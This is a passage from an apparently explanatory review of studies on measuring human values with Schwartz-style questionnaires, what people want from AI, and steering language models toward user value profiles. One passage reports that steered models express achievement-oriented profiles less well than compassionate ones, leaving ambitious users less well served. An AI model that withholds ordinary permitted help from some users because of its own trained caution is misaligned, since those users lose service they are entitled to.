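One practical reason for the difference, seen in the energy opinions, is that universalism overlapped with several of the energy values. If the municipality proposed wind turbines, one resident might support them to protect the climate and another might oppose them to protect the landscape. Both could have the same high score for universalism, and even the 19-value version would not separate them, because both care about nature. An assistant would find the disagreement immediately if it asked them to choose between sustainability and landscape preservation.

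However, agreement was low for the new lists too. The comparison also favoured them, since the researchers had built them from the same collections of opinions that the workers labelled. The workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values, probably because Schwartz had decades to refine the wording. The two groups' lists for each topic overlapped but differed, so the values a developer ends up with depend partly on who compiles the lists. People ask chatbots about everything from energy to divorce, so a developer would need a great many lists, none of them tested across cultures as Schwartz's has been. It may be more practical to start with general values and ask users what they mean by them in each case.

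### Seeing values in other people's words

People disagree about which values a piece of text expresses, even after training. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Americans' feeds on X and recruited 1,079 other Americans to rate how strongly the posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The raters first had to take a short course on the values and pass a test with four posts. Each person then rated 30 posts, and the final set contained 5,211 posts.

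One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed substantially about whether it expressed humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about what they can tell from a stranger's appearance.

On average, two people's ratings of the same post correlated at only 0.201. One person's ratings correlated at 0.260 with the average of everyone else's. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because most ratings were 0. If two people each see a faint trace of a different value, their ratings correlate at about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both see no values at all, they agree perfectly, but the calculation has to leave that pair of ratings out. The rating procedure may have lowered agreement further. Raters judged broad groups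 of values first and considered the narrower values only in the groups they thought a post expressed, so one early difference could change several ratings.

The average gap between one person's rating and the average of the others avoids some of these problems. It was about 1.6 points for humility and for caring, 1.5 for dependability and 0.4 for personal security. The gap for personal security is probably small because few posts express it and most people gave it a 0. People disagreed most about some of the values that matter most in the worker's case, including caring and dependability, the two halves of benevolence.

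Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Two users could therefore disagree about whether the same chatbot answer respects their values, partly because their values differ.

Questions about concrete cases helped predict these differences. Epstein and colleagues trained a language model to estimate the average rating of each post, and its estimates correlated with individuals' ratings at 0.294. When they added each person's answers to 25 questions about the values in particular posts, the correlation rose to 0.334. The gain is modest, but a developer could collect these answers from a user in a few minutes.

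### Do people endorse answers that fit their profile?

Someone can recognise an appeal to tradition in a text without agreeing with it. Step 3 concerns agreement, which Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured directly in *Value Portrait*. They selected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column or an online forum, and had a language model write five different answers to each. They then asked 681 people to rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, from 1 to 6, with about 46 people rating each answer. The same people completed the 21-item portrait questionnaire, so Han and colleagues could calculate which values were associated with higher ratings for each answer.

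| Question | Answer | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend has started taking drugs | Bring in an adult you trust | Conformity, 0.53 | Self-direction, −0.36 |
| Boredom leads to impulse spending | Look for free adventures, such as exploring the city | Hedonism, 0.35 | Security, −0.34 |
| What to do about loneliness | Get back in touch with family and old friends | Achievement, 0.49 | Tradition, −0.40 |
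| What is love? | A feeling and an activity that needs constant care | Power, 0.33 | Universalism, −0.38 |

The first two rows make sense. The last two are odd, because most people would expect advice about family and old friends to appeal to people who value tradition, not to ambitious people.

These surprises could mean that intuition is a poor guide to who will like an answer. Han and colleagues found other signs of this. When they first asked the language model for answers that expressed a particular value, only about 11% of the answers appealed to people who held that value. They also took 20 items each from ValueNet and FULCRA, two collections of short texts that people or language models had labelled with values. The label matched the values of the people who endorsed the text for only one item from ValueNet and two from FULCRA. But each item had only 40 respondents. If holding the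 labelled value correlated with agreement at 0.2, a test that small would miss it about three times in four.

The odd rows could also be due to chance. With 520 answers and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations. Han and colleagues kept the 549 that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction, but up to about 260 would pass the significance test even if values had no influence on ratings. They point out that answers tended to appeal to people with neighbouring values on the circle and put off people with opposite ones. This doesn't rule out chance, because people's scores for neighbouring values are correlated, so an answer that happens to correlate with benevolence will often correlate with universalism too.

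We can find out by testing the correlations on people who did not help to produce them. Song and colleagues did this with 559 of the participants and 24,320 of their ratings, as part of a study of whether questionnaires describe language models. They divided the participants into five groups, used four to work out which values each answer appealed to, and predicted the ratings of the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They compared each person's ratings of different answers to the same question, which is close to the information needed to personalise a chatbot.

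The held-out participants identified more with answers that matched their profiles, and chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.001). This is direct evidence for step 3, but the effect was tiny, with a correlation of 0.060. At that size, someone guessing from a participant's profile which of two answers they would prefer would be right about 52% of the time.

Better measurement would probably raise the figure. The questionnaire has only two or three items for each value, and each answer's correlations are based on about 40 people, too few for precise estimates. But correcting for the questionnaire's average reliability of 0.57 would raise 0.060 only to about 0.08, so most of the weakness must have other causes. People may have liked an answer because it was practical, well written or suited to the situation. They also rated answers to other people's problems and didn't have to act on those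 answers.

A value profile is therefore a reasonable first guess about a user when nothing else is available, but what the user writes about the problem should count for much more. If the worker mentions wanting to be there for the parent's last months, that is better evidence about this decision than a benevolence score.

### Values that people refuse to trade

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022) that one person's values can differ in kind as well as in strength. He criticises expected utility theory, which describes a person's choices by giving each outcome a number and multiplying it by the outcome's probability. The theory treats a liking for a flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against eating pork as preferences that differ only in weight. But people treat the taboo as non-negotiable, while they will happily swap one flavour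 for another.

Miller adds that kinds of values differ in how they change with age, how they pass from one person to another and how honestly people report them. People have little reason to lie about wanting an aisle seat, but they often profess political and religious values in public that they don't follow in private. An AI system that handles food and film preferences well may therefore fail on religion or sex, so developers should test each kind separately.

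A single scale handles the pork taboo badly. Suppose an assistant that orders meals scores them for taste from 0 to 10 and subtracts 1,000 points for pork. It will never knowingly order pork. But if one dish in a hundred at a restaurant contains pork by mistake, that risk lowers a meal's expected score by 10 points, as much as the difference between the best meal and the worst. The assistant would avoid almost every restaurant where such mistakes happen, including many where its user is content to eat. If the developer reduces the penalty to 100 points, the same risk lowers the score by a sensible 1 point. But the assistant would then accept one serving of pork if it meant that eleven other meals were superb instead of terrible. The user would find that trade insulting, and no single penalty fixes both problems.

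Schwartz's questionnaires partly avoid this objection because they leave out tastes such as a liking for jelly beans. But they combine duties with milder commitments. In the 40-item portraits, the tradition score is the average of a respondent's answers to four descriptions, which concern religious duty, keeping up customs, modesty and being satisfied with what one has. Someone who answers 6 for religious duty and 2 for each of the others scores 3, the same as someone who answers 3 throughout, even though the first person may have absolute religious rules and the second may have none. The Value Survey lets respondents mark a value as supremely important, but even that rating doesn't show whether they would ever trade it for something else. People can consider their family's security supremely important and still accept a slightly riskier job for better pay.

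The best reply to Miller is that an AI system can use rules and weights together. The user's rules remove some options, and the system uses the weights to choose among the rest. A rule against knowingly ordering pork lets the assistant use ordinary restaurants without assigning the taboo a weight. Rules can also be ranked. Islamic law permits eating pork to avoid starvation, so survival takes priority over the taboo, but flavour does not. Value profiles still have a role, but only after the system has learned the rules from another source.

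Miller grants that a powerful enough AI might in principle work out such differences from a vast record of human behaviour. It would be hard to know whether the AI had got them right. Asking is a simpler way to learn one user's rules. For example, the worker may have promised the parent never to use a nursing home. An assistant that balanced benevolence against security might recommend a good home as a compromise, because it could not tell from any of these questionnaires' scores that the worker had already ruled that out.

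## What people value for themselves and what they want from AI

Even if a questionnaire predicted exactly what the worker would decide about the sick parent, a developer would not know how the worker wants an AI system to behave while helping with the decision. Step 4 of the argument assumes that people's answers about their own lives also indicate what they want from AI.

The values people hold for themselves can differ from the ones they want in others. A mountaineer who loves risk can still want a cautious surgeon. Love of risk is one of the mountaineer's personal values, which guide their own life. Caution is a role-specific value, which they want in anyone who does a surgeon's job. AI systems also do jobs for people, so personal values may be the wrong ones to give them.

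### Three questions a survey could ask

The same person can give different answers depending on whether a survey asks what they value, what an AI should value, or what an AI should do for them.

| Value | What do you value? | What should an AI value? | What should an AI do for you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A manager wants authority over other people | The manager doesn't want an AI that seeks authority, least of all over the manager | Help the manager win a promotion |
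| Independence | A novelist wants to set her own goals | She wants an AI that follows instructions | Suggest plots and leave the choice to her |
| Tradition | An atheist ranks religious custom last | The atheist wants an AI that respects other people's customs | Leave religion out of the atheist's wedding, but include it in a devout aunt's funeral |

If a developer copied these three people's value profiles into an AI, the manager would get an AI that competes with them, the novelist would get one that pursues its own plans, and the atheist would get one that plans the wrong kind of funeral for their aunt.

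A simple equation separates copying a profile from using it to make predictions. Let *v* be how important a value is to someone, and *w* how much that person wants an AI to have it, on the same scale. Then

*w* = *a* + *bv* + error,

where *a* is the part of the wish that doesn't depend on the person's own values, and *b* is how much the wish changes when *v* rises by one point. Copying a profile assumes that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If people who value independence want an obedient AI, *b* is negative. Copying then gives the wrong result, but a developer who knew *b* could still use the scores to predict what people want. If everyone wants an honest AI regardless of how they rank honesty in their own lives, *b* is 0 and the scores are no help.

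### Schwartz's values, asked about an AI

*ValueCompass* asked 112 people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI assistants should align with each of the 56 items in the Schwartz Value Survey. The sample included four people per country for each of four scenarios: healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services.

Many respondents called ambition, wealth, health and enjoying life irrelevant to AI, often because an AI is a machine. An AI can't fall ill, but it can protect a patient's health, so these respondents probably thought the question was about the AI's own life. The wording allowed both readings because the researchers had rewritten some items to refer to the user, such as loyalty to "the human's friends and group", but left others, such as being at peace with oneself, unchanged. When explaining in their own words which values an AI should uphold, 28 respondents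 said it should remain subordinate to humans.

The researchers also gave the items to five language models, which newer models have since replaced. They measured the overlap between people's and models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 0.529, with scores ranging from 0.255 in India to 0.685 in Germany. Each country had only 16 respondents, so these differences are weak evidence about Indians or Germans in general.

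*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) avoided the problem of ill-fitting items by analysing answers people wrote in their own words. The 1,500 respondents were English-speaking online workers across 75 countries, though few came from poorer ones. They imagined instructing a language model how to behave in every task, and described in two to five sentences the traits it should show and the behaviour they didn't want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then sorted the answers using an adapted version of the ValueCompass list.

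| Trait | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Creativity and curiosity | 131 | 7 | 3 |
| Human likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influence over users, including bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |
| Independence and choosing its own goals | 4 | 0 | 8 |
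| Loyalty | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wealth | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Respondents requested truthfulness most often, at 49%, and no other trait reached 25%. Truthfulness isn't one of Schwartz's 56 items. The closest item is honesty, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted separately and which 9% of respondents requested.

Schwartz's values also group traits that people want from AI with traits they rarely request. Self-direction ranks near the top of the pan-cultural hierarchy, and its items include creativity, curiosity, independence and choosing one's own goals. Respondents often asked for a creative AI but hardly ever for an independent one. Benevolence, which ranks first, includes being helpful, loyal and forgiving. Hundreds of people asked for a helpful AI, two asked for a loyal one and nobody asked for a forgiving one. An AI built to score high on both values would therefore have some traits that people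 request and some that they seldom or never mention.

Respondents also meant different things by truthfulness. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and judge for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group wanted scientific or fact-checked claims. Others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular. If the worker asked whether nursing homes shorten lives, an AI could satisfy those who wanted expert consensus by reporting what most experts believe, but someone who distrusts experts might call that answer censorship.

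The counts are approximate. When two people independently coded a tenth of the answers, their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Leaving out a trait also doesn't mean rejecting it. People may take some good behaviour for granted, and few would think to mention loyalty in an answer of a few sentences.

### Control, connection and culture

Someone who values independence might want less of it in an AI, because an independent machine could get in their way. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found a similar pattern across cultural groups. In a pilot study, respondents saw pictures with arrows showing how strongly a person and the environment influence each other, and chose the one closest to their ideal. The scale ran from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences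 the environment). The average was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese respondents.

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected to it, then chose the description closer to their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. The percentages below come from four of those pairs.

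| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should interact on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

European Americans had the strongest desire for people to shape their surroundings and were the least willing to let an AI do so, which fits a negative *b*. However, Chinese respondents also wanted control, with an average of 3.72, well above the midpoint of 3. Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in the importance of control, 17% for connection and 33% for the combined score on the nine pairs.

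This evidence can't establish *b* for individuals, because Ge and colleagues used different people in the pilot and the main study. Within each group, those who most want to influence their surroundings might want more autonomy for AI, less, or the same amount. The samples also differed in other ways, including gender: 70% of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The differences between groups remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences could still matter. The two American groups answered in English and the Chinese group in Chinese, so translation may account for part of the gap.

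### What people teach a machine

People's own behaviour can also be compared with what they want a machine to do. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that when a driver's own interest conflicts with the group's, people program autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they would if they were driving themselves. According to de Melo and colleagues, people pay less attention to short-term selfish rewards when they program a machine. A vehicle that copied its owner's driving would therefore cooperate less than one the owner programmed.

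People also change their behaviour when they think an AI will learn from it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets any if the other rejects the offer. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool told some players that their answers would help train an AI. According to WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, 213 people took part, and those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often. A follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil routines in an AI.

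The result may mean that people want AI to be fairer than they are. But the researchers didn't ask players about their motives, and Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Either way, people's choices depend on whether a machine is involved, so an SVO angle from an ordinary money task could understate how cooperative someone wants an AI to be.

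### What personal values can still predict

The case for using personal value scores requires only that they predict what people want from AI, even if people don't want an AI like themselves. There is some evidence that a person's general outlook predicts this. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed Americans about systems such as one that predicts who will repay a loan. Liberal respondents were 15.5% more likely than conservative ones to put the system's fairness ahead of its performance. Political leaning isn't a value score, but this result suggests that people's broad commitments affect what they want from AI.

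The largest test, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), is less encouraging. It used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to sort respondents into 11 profiles by values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. It then compared the profiles' views on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who said good ranged from 49.1% among religious social traditionalists to 62.2% in one of the secular groups. A more liberal secular group was at 54.1%, below several religious groups.

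The profiles accounted for only 0.70% of the variation in individual answers. Overall, 57.4% considered AI good, so guessing "good" for everybody would be right that often. Knowing each person's profile would change the guess only for the religious social traditionalists and raise the accuracy to about 57.6%.

Individual answers predicted people's views of AI much better than profiles did. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 287 pieces of information about each respondent, including age and education. Given one person who considered AI good and one who considered it bad, the model could tell which was which about 77% of the time. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better, a belief about the world that Schwartz's questionnaires don't cover.

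Predictions also transferred poorly between countries. When Flanders and Nungsari trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one, the average success rate fell to about 65%. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 55%, barely better than chance. Developers therefore could not safely assume that a link between values and views of AI found in one country holds in another.

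These results are evidence against using broad profiles to predict whether people approve of AI, but they are weaker evidence about which values people want an AI to have. Two people who both think AI is good for humanity can disagree about whether it should be warm or impersonal. The World Values Survey also doesn't use the full Schwartz questionnaires, which might be better or worse predictors.

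Personal scores have a stronger advantage when people have no settled view of AI. In the same survey, 4,730 respondents had not heard of AI and another 1,963 didn't know whether it was good or bad. Together they made up about one in six respondents. Most of them could probably still say whether they resemble someone who cares about tradition. A survey limited to people with opinions on AI would leave them out, even though AI will affect them too.

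Personal values also matter more for what an AI recommends than for how it conducts itself. When people describe the AI they want, they mostly ask for conduct that is accurate, polite and safe, which doesn't determine what the AI should recommend. A truthful and polite assistant still has to decide how much of its answer to devote to the worker's income and how much to the parent's comfort. How the worker ranks security and benevolence is relevant to that decision, even if it doesn't show what tone the worker would like. Developers could therefore take rules of conduct from surveys about AI and use personal values, with the cautions of the previous section, to choose which goals to discuss.

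### What direct questions add, and how much the wording matters

Asking people directly which values AI should follow avoids having to infer the answer from their personal values. It also corrects developers' guesses about what the public wants. Jakesch and colleagues replaced the items in the Schwartz Value Survey with 12 values from published AI ethics guidelines and asked people to choose the five most important. In a sample matched to the US population, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. People who worked on AI chose safety and performance less often and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. Developers who relied on their own judgement would therefore have put less weight on safety than the public did.

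Direct questions can also show how what people want from AI depends on its job. When fairness conflicted with performance, respondents favoured performance in a system that diagnoses disease or recommends films, but fairness in one that approves loans or selects advertisements. A value questionnaire gives each person one score for universalism, and that score can't explain why a preference reverses between medical diagnosis and loan approval.

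But the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, more than 60% of respondents put privacy among the five most important of 12 listed values. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents answered in their own words, only 2% asked for it. Random choices from the list would include privacy 42% of the time, and a list reminds people of things they would not have thought of. The samples and the AI systems also differed, so the question format doesn't explain the whole gap. A list can also leave out values people care about. Truthfulness, the most common request in the open answers, was not among the 12.

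Small changes in wording also matter. In pilot studies, Jakesch and colleagues found that people didn't understand "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the researchers used "safety" and "social good" instead. They also wrote "human autonomy" so that people wouldn't think of self-driving cars. The question that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied mentioned professional help and storytelling as examples of different contexts, and respondents often said they wanted the AI to behave differently in those same contexts.

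Ge and colleagues also asked about hypothetical future AI systems, and they don't know whether the answers predict how people would treat a real one. Someone who likes the idea of an AI that needs care may soon tire of it. Even people using a real chatbot don't always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same project and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had preferred the response with the most mistakes, probably without noticing them. People's statements and choices are therefore not enough to identify a truthful AI, though this doesn't show that people care little about truth.

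### Asking the same people all three questions

None of these studies asked the same people what they value, what an AI should value and what an AI should do for them. A study that asked all three questions could estimate *a* and *b* for each value. It would need to use the same values and rating scale throughout, specify the AI's job, and vary the order of the questions so that people didn't repeat their first answers.

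| Possible result | Example | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| *a* near 0 and *b* near 1 | People want an AI to care about nature as much as they do | Copy the personal score |
| *a* high and *b* near 0 | Nearly everyone wants a truthful AI | Use one rule for all users |
| *b* negative | Independent people want an obedient AI | Predict from the score, but in reverse |
| *b* different in each country | Valuing independence predicts opposite wishes in two countries | Estimate *b* separately in each country |
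| *b* near 0, but people disagree | Some want a humanlike AI and others find it creepy | Ask each user |

The study would have to ask the questions about AI at least twice, some weeks apart, because a weak correlation between people's own values and what they want from AI could have two causes. People may want different things from an AI than from themselves, or they may not yet have stable views about AI. Suppose the true correlation between a personal value and the corresponding wish for AI is 0.5. If the personal score has a reliability of 0.6 and the answer about AI has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be only 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.24. Without repeated answers, researchers could mistake this for evidence that personal values hardly matter. If the answers about AI proved unstable, personal scores would be more useful than they appear from the observed correlation,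 at least until people had more experience with AI.

Comparing the two questions about AI would also reveal a conflict that a personal value scale can't detect. The manager may want an assistant that helps outmanoeuvre a colleague, but want AI systems in general to treat both of them fairly. If many people answered this way, a developer who followed what users want for themselves would build an AI that most of them wouldn't want their colleagues to have.

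## Turning a value profile into a model's behaviour

Step 5 of the argument assumes that developers can build a profile into a model and check the result. A profile is a list of numbers, so developers need a way to make it change what the model writes. They can describe the profile in the model's instructions, use it to reward the model during training, or alter the model's internal calculations while it writes. These are all forms of steering, which means shifting a model's output towards a value.

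### An early attempt

The game-playing agents in McKee's study lost reward when their SVO angle differed from a target. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on a similar principle, using Schwartz's ten values instead of a single angle.

1. They collected about 20,000 answers from language models, mostly to dangerous questions. This dataset is called FULCRA.
2. They gave each answer ten labels, one per value: +1 if the answer supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it has no connection with it. GPT-4 did most of the labelling, and people with psychology degrees corrected the labels on which its repeated attempts disagreed most.
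3. They trained a smaller model to predict the ten labels of a new answer. It got 87% of them right.
4. They rewarded the chatbot for answers whose predicted labels came close to a target. This method is called BaseAlign.

If *V* is the list of labels for an answer and *E* is the target, the reward is

*R* = −distance(*V*, *E*).

Yao and colleagues used the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists differ. Their main target was 1 for security, conformity, benevolence, universalism and achievement, and 0 for the other five values. One of their questions was how much a hitman costs. An answer that warned the user and offered help supported security, conformity and benevolence. It differed from the target on two values, so its reward was −2. An answer that listed prices supported achievement but opposed security and conformity. It differed on four values, so its reward was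 −4. Training therefore makes the warning more likely.

Yao and colleagues chose this target themselves rather than taking it from a survey. They picked four values because unsafe answers tended to oppose them, and achievement because it went with basic competence. Their method made Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, more harmless than ordinary training on human preferences did with the same data, and with a smaller loss of helpfulness. This is evidence that Schwartz's values can serve as a compact way to encode safety rules, but not that a population's scores make a good target.

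BaseAlign also applies the whole target to every answer. This does little harm when the target for hedonism is 0, but few scores in a real person's profile are 0. If the worker with the sick parent valued pleasure highly, the reward would favour a little hedonism in every answer, including one about the parent's medication.

### Selecting the values that a question raises

Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid this problem by selecting values separately for each question. Their 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, came from the survey of 959 Americans described earlier. They had language models write 1,501 dilemmas that each set two values from different parts of the circle against each other and end with a request for advice. Other language models checked that both sides were about equally defensible.

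For each value *v*, the system calculates

*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ,

where *u*ᵥ is the user's centred score and *r*ᵥ is the value's relevance to the question. A language model sets the relevance at 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then steers towards the two values with the highest products. If no value is relevant, as in a request to convert miles into kilometres, it leaves the model alone.

Suppose that the worker asks whether to resign, and that the relevant part of the worker's profile looks like this. The scores are invented.

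| Value | Centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | +0.9 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Personal security | +0.8 | 1 | +0.80 |
| Dependability | +0.7 | 1 | +0.70 |
| Self-direction of action | +1.2 | 0.5 | +0.60 |
| Protection of nature | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Tradition | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

The system selects caring and personal security. It leaves out protection of nature, which has the highest score in the profile, because that value is irrelevant to the question. Achievement and tradition are relevant, but the worker ranks them below average, so the prompt lists them as lower priorities.

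For this worker, selecting values does little to resolve the dilemma, because the selection includes both of the values in conflict, caring and personal security. The prompt describes both as strongly valued and instructs the model to recommend one side, but it omits the scores, which show that caring scored slightly higher. The method would give clearer guidance for a worker who ranked personal security well below average, because it would then select caring and dependability and push the model towards recommending resignation.

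The formula also gives an irrelevant value a score of 0, which is higher than the score of a relevant value that the user ranks below their average. If only one relevant value were above that average, the rule as written would put an irrelevant value in second place.

### Prompting, activation steering and LoRA-DPO

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of steering a model towards the selected values, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

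Prompting is the simplest method. The prompt contains the names and definitions of the two values, and an instruction to make the recommendation consistent with them without mentioning the values.

Activation steering works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took about 137 pairs of short answers for each value, in which one answer expressed the value and the other did not. They ran both through the model and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. This direction is the steering vector for the value. While the model writes, the system changes the activations *h* in several layers to

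*h* + *α*(*v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the vectors for the two selected values and *α* sets the strength.

LoRA-DPO is a way of training a model that combines two techniques. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores the changes in a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original model untouched. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each value and switched on the two that a question required.

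They tested each method with all 152 profiles on 132 dilemmas not used in training. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. They calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. The correlation is 1 if the values are in the same order in both, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Another language model rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

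| Method | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 |
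| LoRA-DPO and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Two well-chosen values worked better than the full profile, which contains more information. The lower priorities contributed to this, since removing them from the prompt in a separate test reduced the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295. Selection also beat the full profile on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, by 0.354 to 0.214.

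One of the published examples resembles the worker's case. A photographer or writer has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but coordinates medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the evenings. The user's profile puts achievement, self-direction and control of resources first, with dependability moderately high. The model recommended staying without personalisation, but going under every method that used the profile. The system could target only two values and selected achievement and self-direction, which left out dependability even though the neighbours relied on it. This limit can easily exclude a value that matters to the user and matters even more to other people.

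### What human readers noticed

Language models wrote these dilemmas, decided which values were relevant and graded the answers, so it matters whether people saw the same changes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to read answers and rate from 1 to 6 how much each one emphasised particular values. For the values the system had selected, the average rating rose from 4.44 without personalisation to 4.62 with the targeted prompt. The change is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031) but small, and much less impressive than the near-tripling of the rank correlation.

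The two results are compatible because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If an ordinary answer scores 4.4 for security and 4.3 for caring, adding 0.2 to caring reverses their order, although many readers would barely notice. The readers also saw only the targeted prompt, which is weaker than the combined methods, so nobody knows how much they would have noticed with LoRA-DPO.

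Human raters also judged the logic of personalised answers less harshly than the language model did. On a sample of answers, the model's average logic rating fell from 3.97 without personalisation to 3.41 with the strongest method, while the average from 52 human raters fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. But the human raters agreed poorly with one another, so their average is not a firm standard either.

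The study measures whether a model can express a value profile, and doesn't show that users felt better served. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told readers to ignore their own values and whether they agreed with the advice, because people asked whether an answer reflects their values may respond to its tone or quality instead. Step 3 covers whether the person behind the profile would endorse the result, and the direct evidence there was a correlation of only 0.060.

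Some profiles were also harder to express than others. On Qwen3-8B, another small model, the strongest method reached a correlation of 0.68 for users who put concern for all people first, but only 0.47 for users who put achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' ordinary training makes them cautious and considerate, and that steering towards self-enhancement works against that training. An ambitious user would therefore get a less personalised service than a compassionate one. Some developers may be happy with that when the user wants power over other people, but it is harder to defend when the user only wants to do well at work.

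### Survey ratings as training data

BaseAlign and LoRA-DPO both need many example answers. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on survey ratings, which are easier to collect. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and asked three small models to rate each one from 1 to 6. They then trained each model to repeat its own ratings for nine of the values but to answer 1 for every statement about the tenth.

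The models learned this easily. On statements they had not been trained on, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.6 or less. Nie and colleagues also tested whether the models' judgements changed. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. A model trained to rate security lower should become less likely to side with the writer.

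The score below measures how far a model's probabilities moved towards the verdict Nie and colleagues expected. A switch from certainty in one verdict to certainty in the opposite one would score 200.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
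| Average for seven values | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The ratings carried over to judgements, and with the same amount of data they did so better than DPO or activation steering. But the effect was mostly modest and depended heavily on the model and the value. The conformity ratings did not carry over in any case, even though the models had learned to rate conformity lower.

Wording explains part of this failure. Most of the conformity statements were about following or respecting rules, while statements about other values more often described doing something. When Nie and colleagues rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the score became positive for all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements in less active terms turned Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8. A developer could therefore train a model on the right rating for the right value and still push it in the wrong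 direction because of how the statement was phrased.

Raising a value was harder than lowering it, probably because the models already rated most values highly. When Nie and colleagues trained the models to answer 6, the average shift was 0.6 to 3.6 points. This limits what the study shows about building a person's profile into a model, which would require raising some values and lowering others at once. The training ratings also came from the models and the researchers, not from people's own value profiles.

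A further test used text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals. Models given a lower value for achievement scored fewer points in all three cases. Lowering the value for power had mixed effects, perhaps because the statements described legitimate authority and reputation, while the games counted ruthless ways of getting ahead.

### How strongly, and for how long

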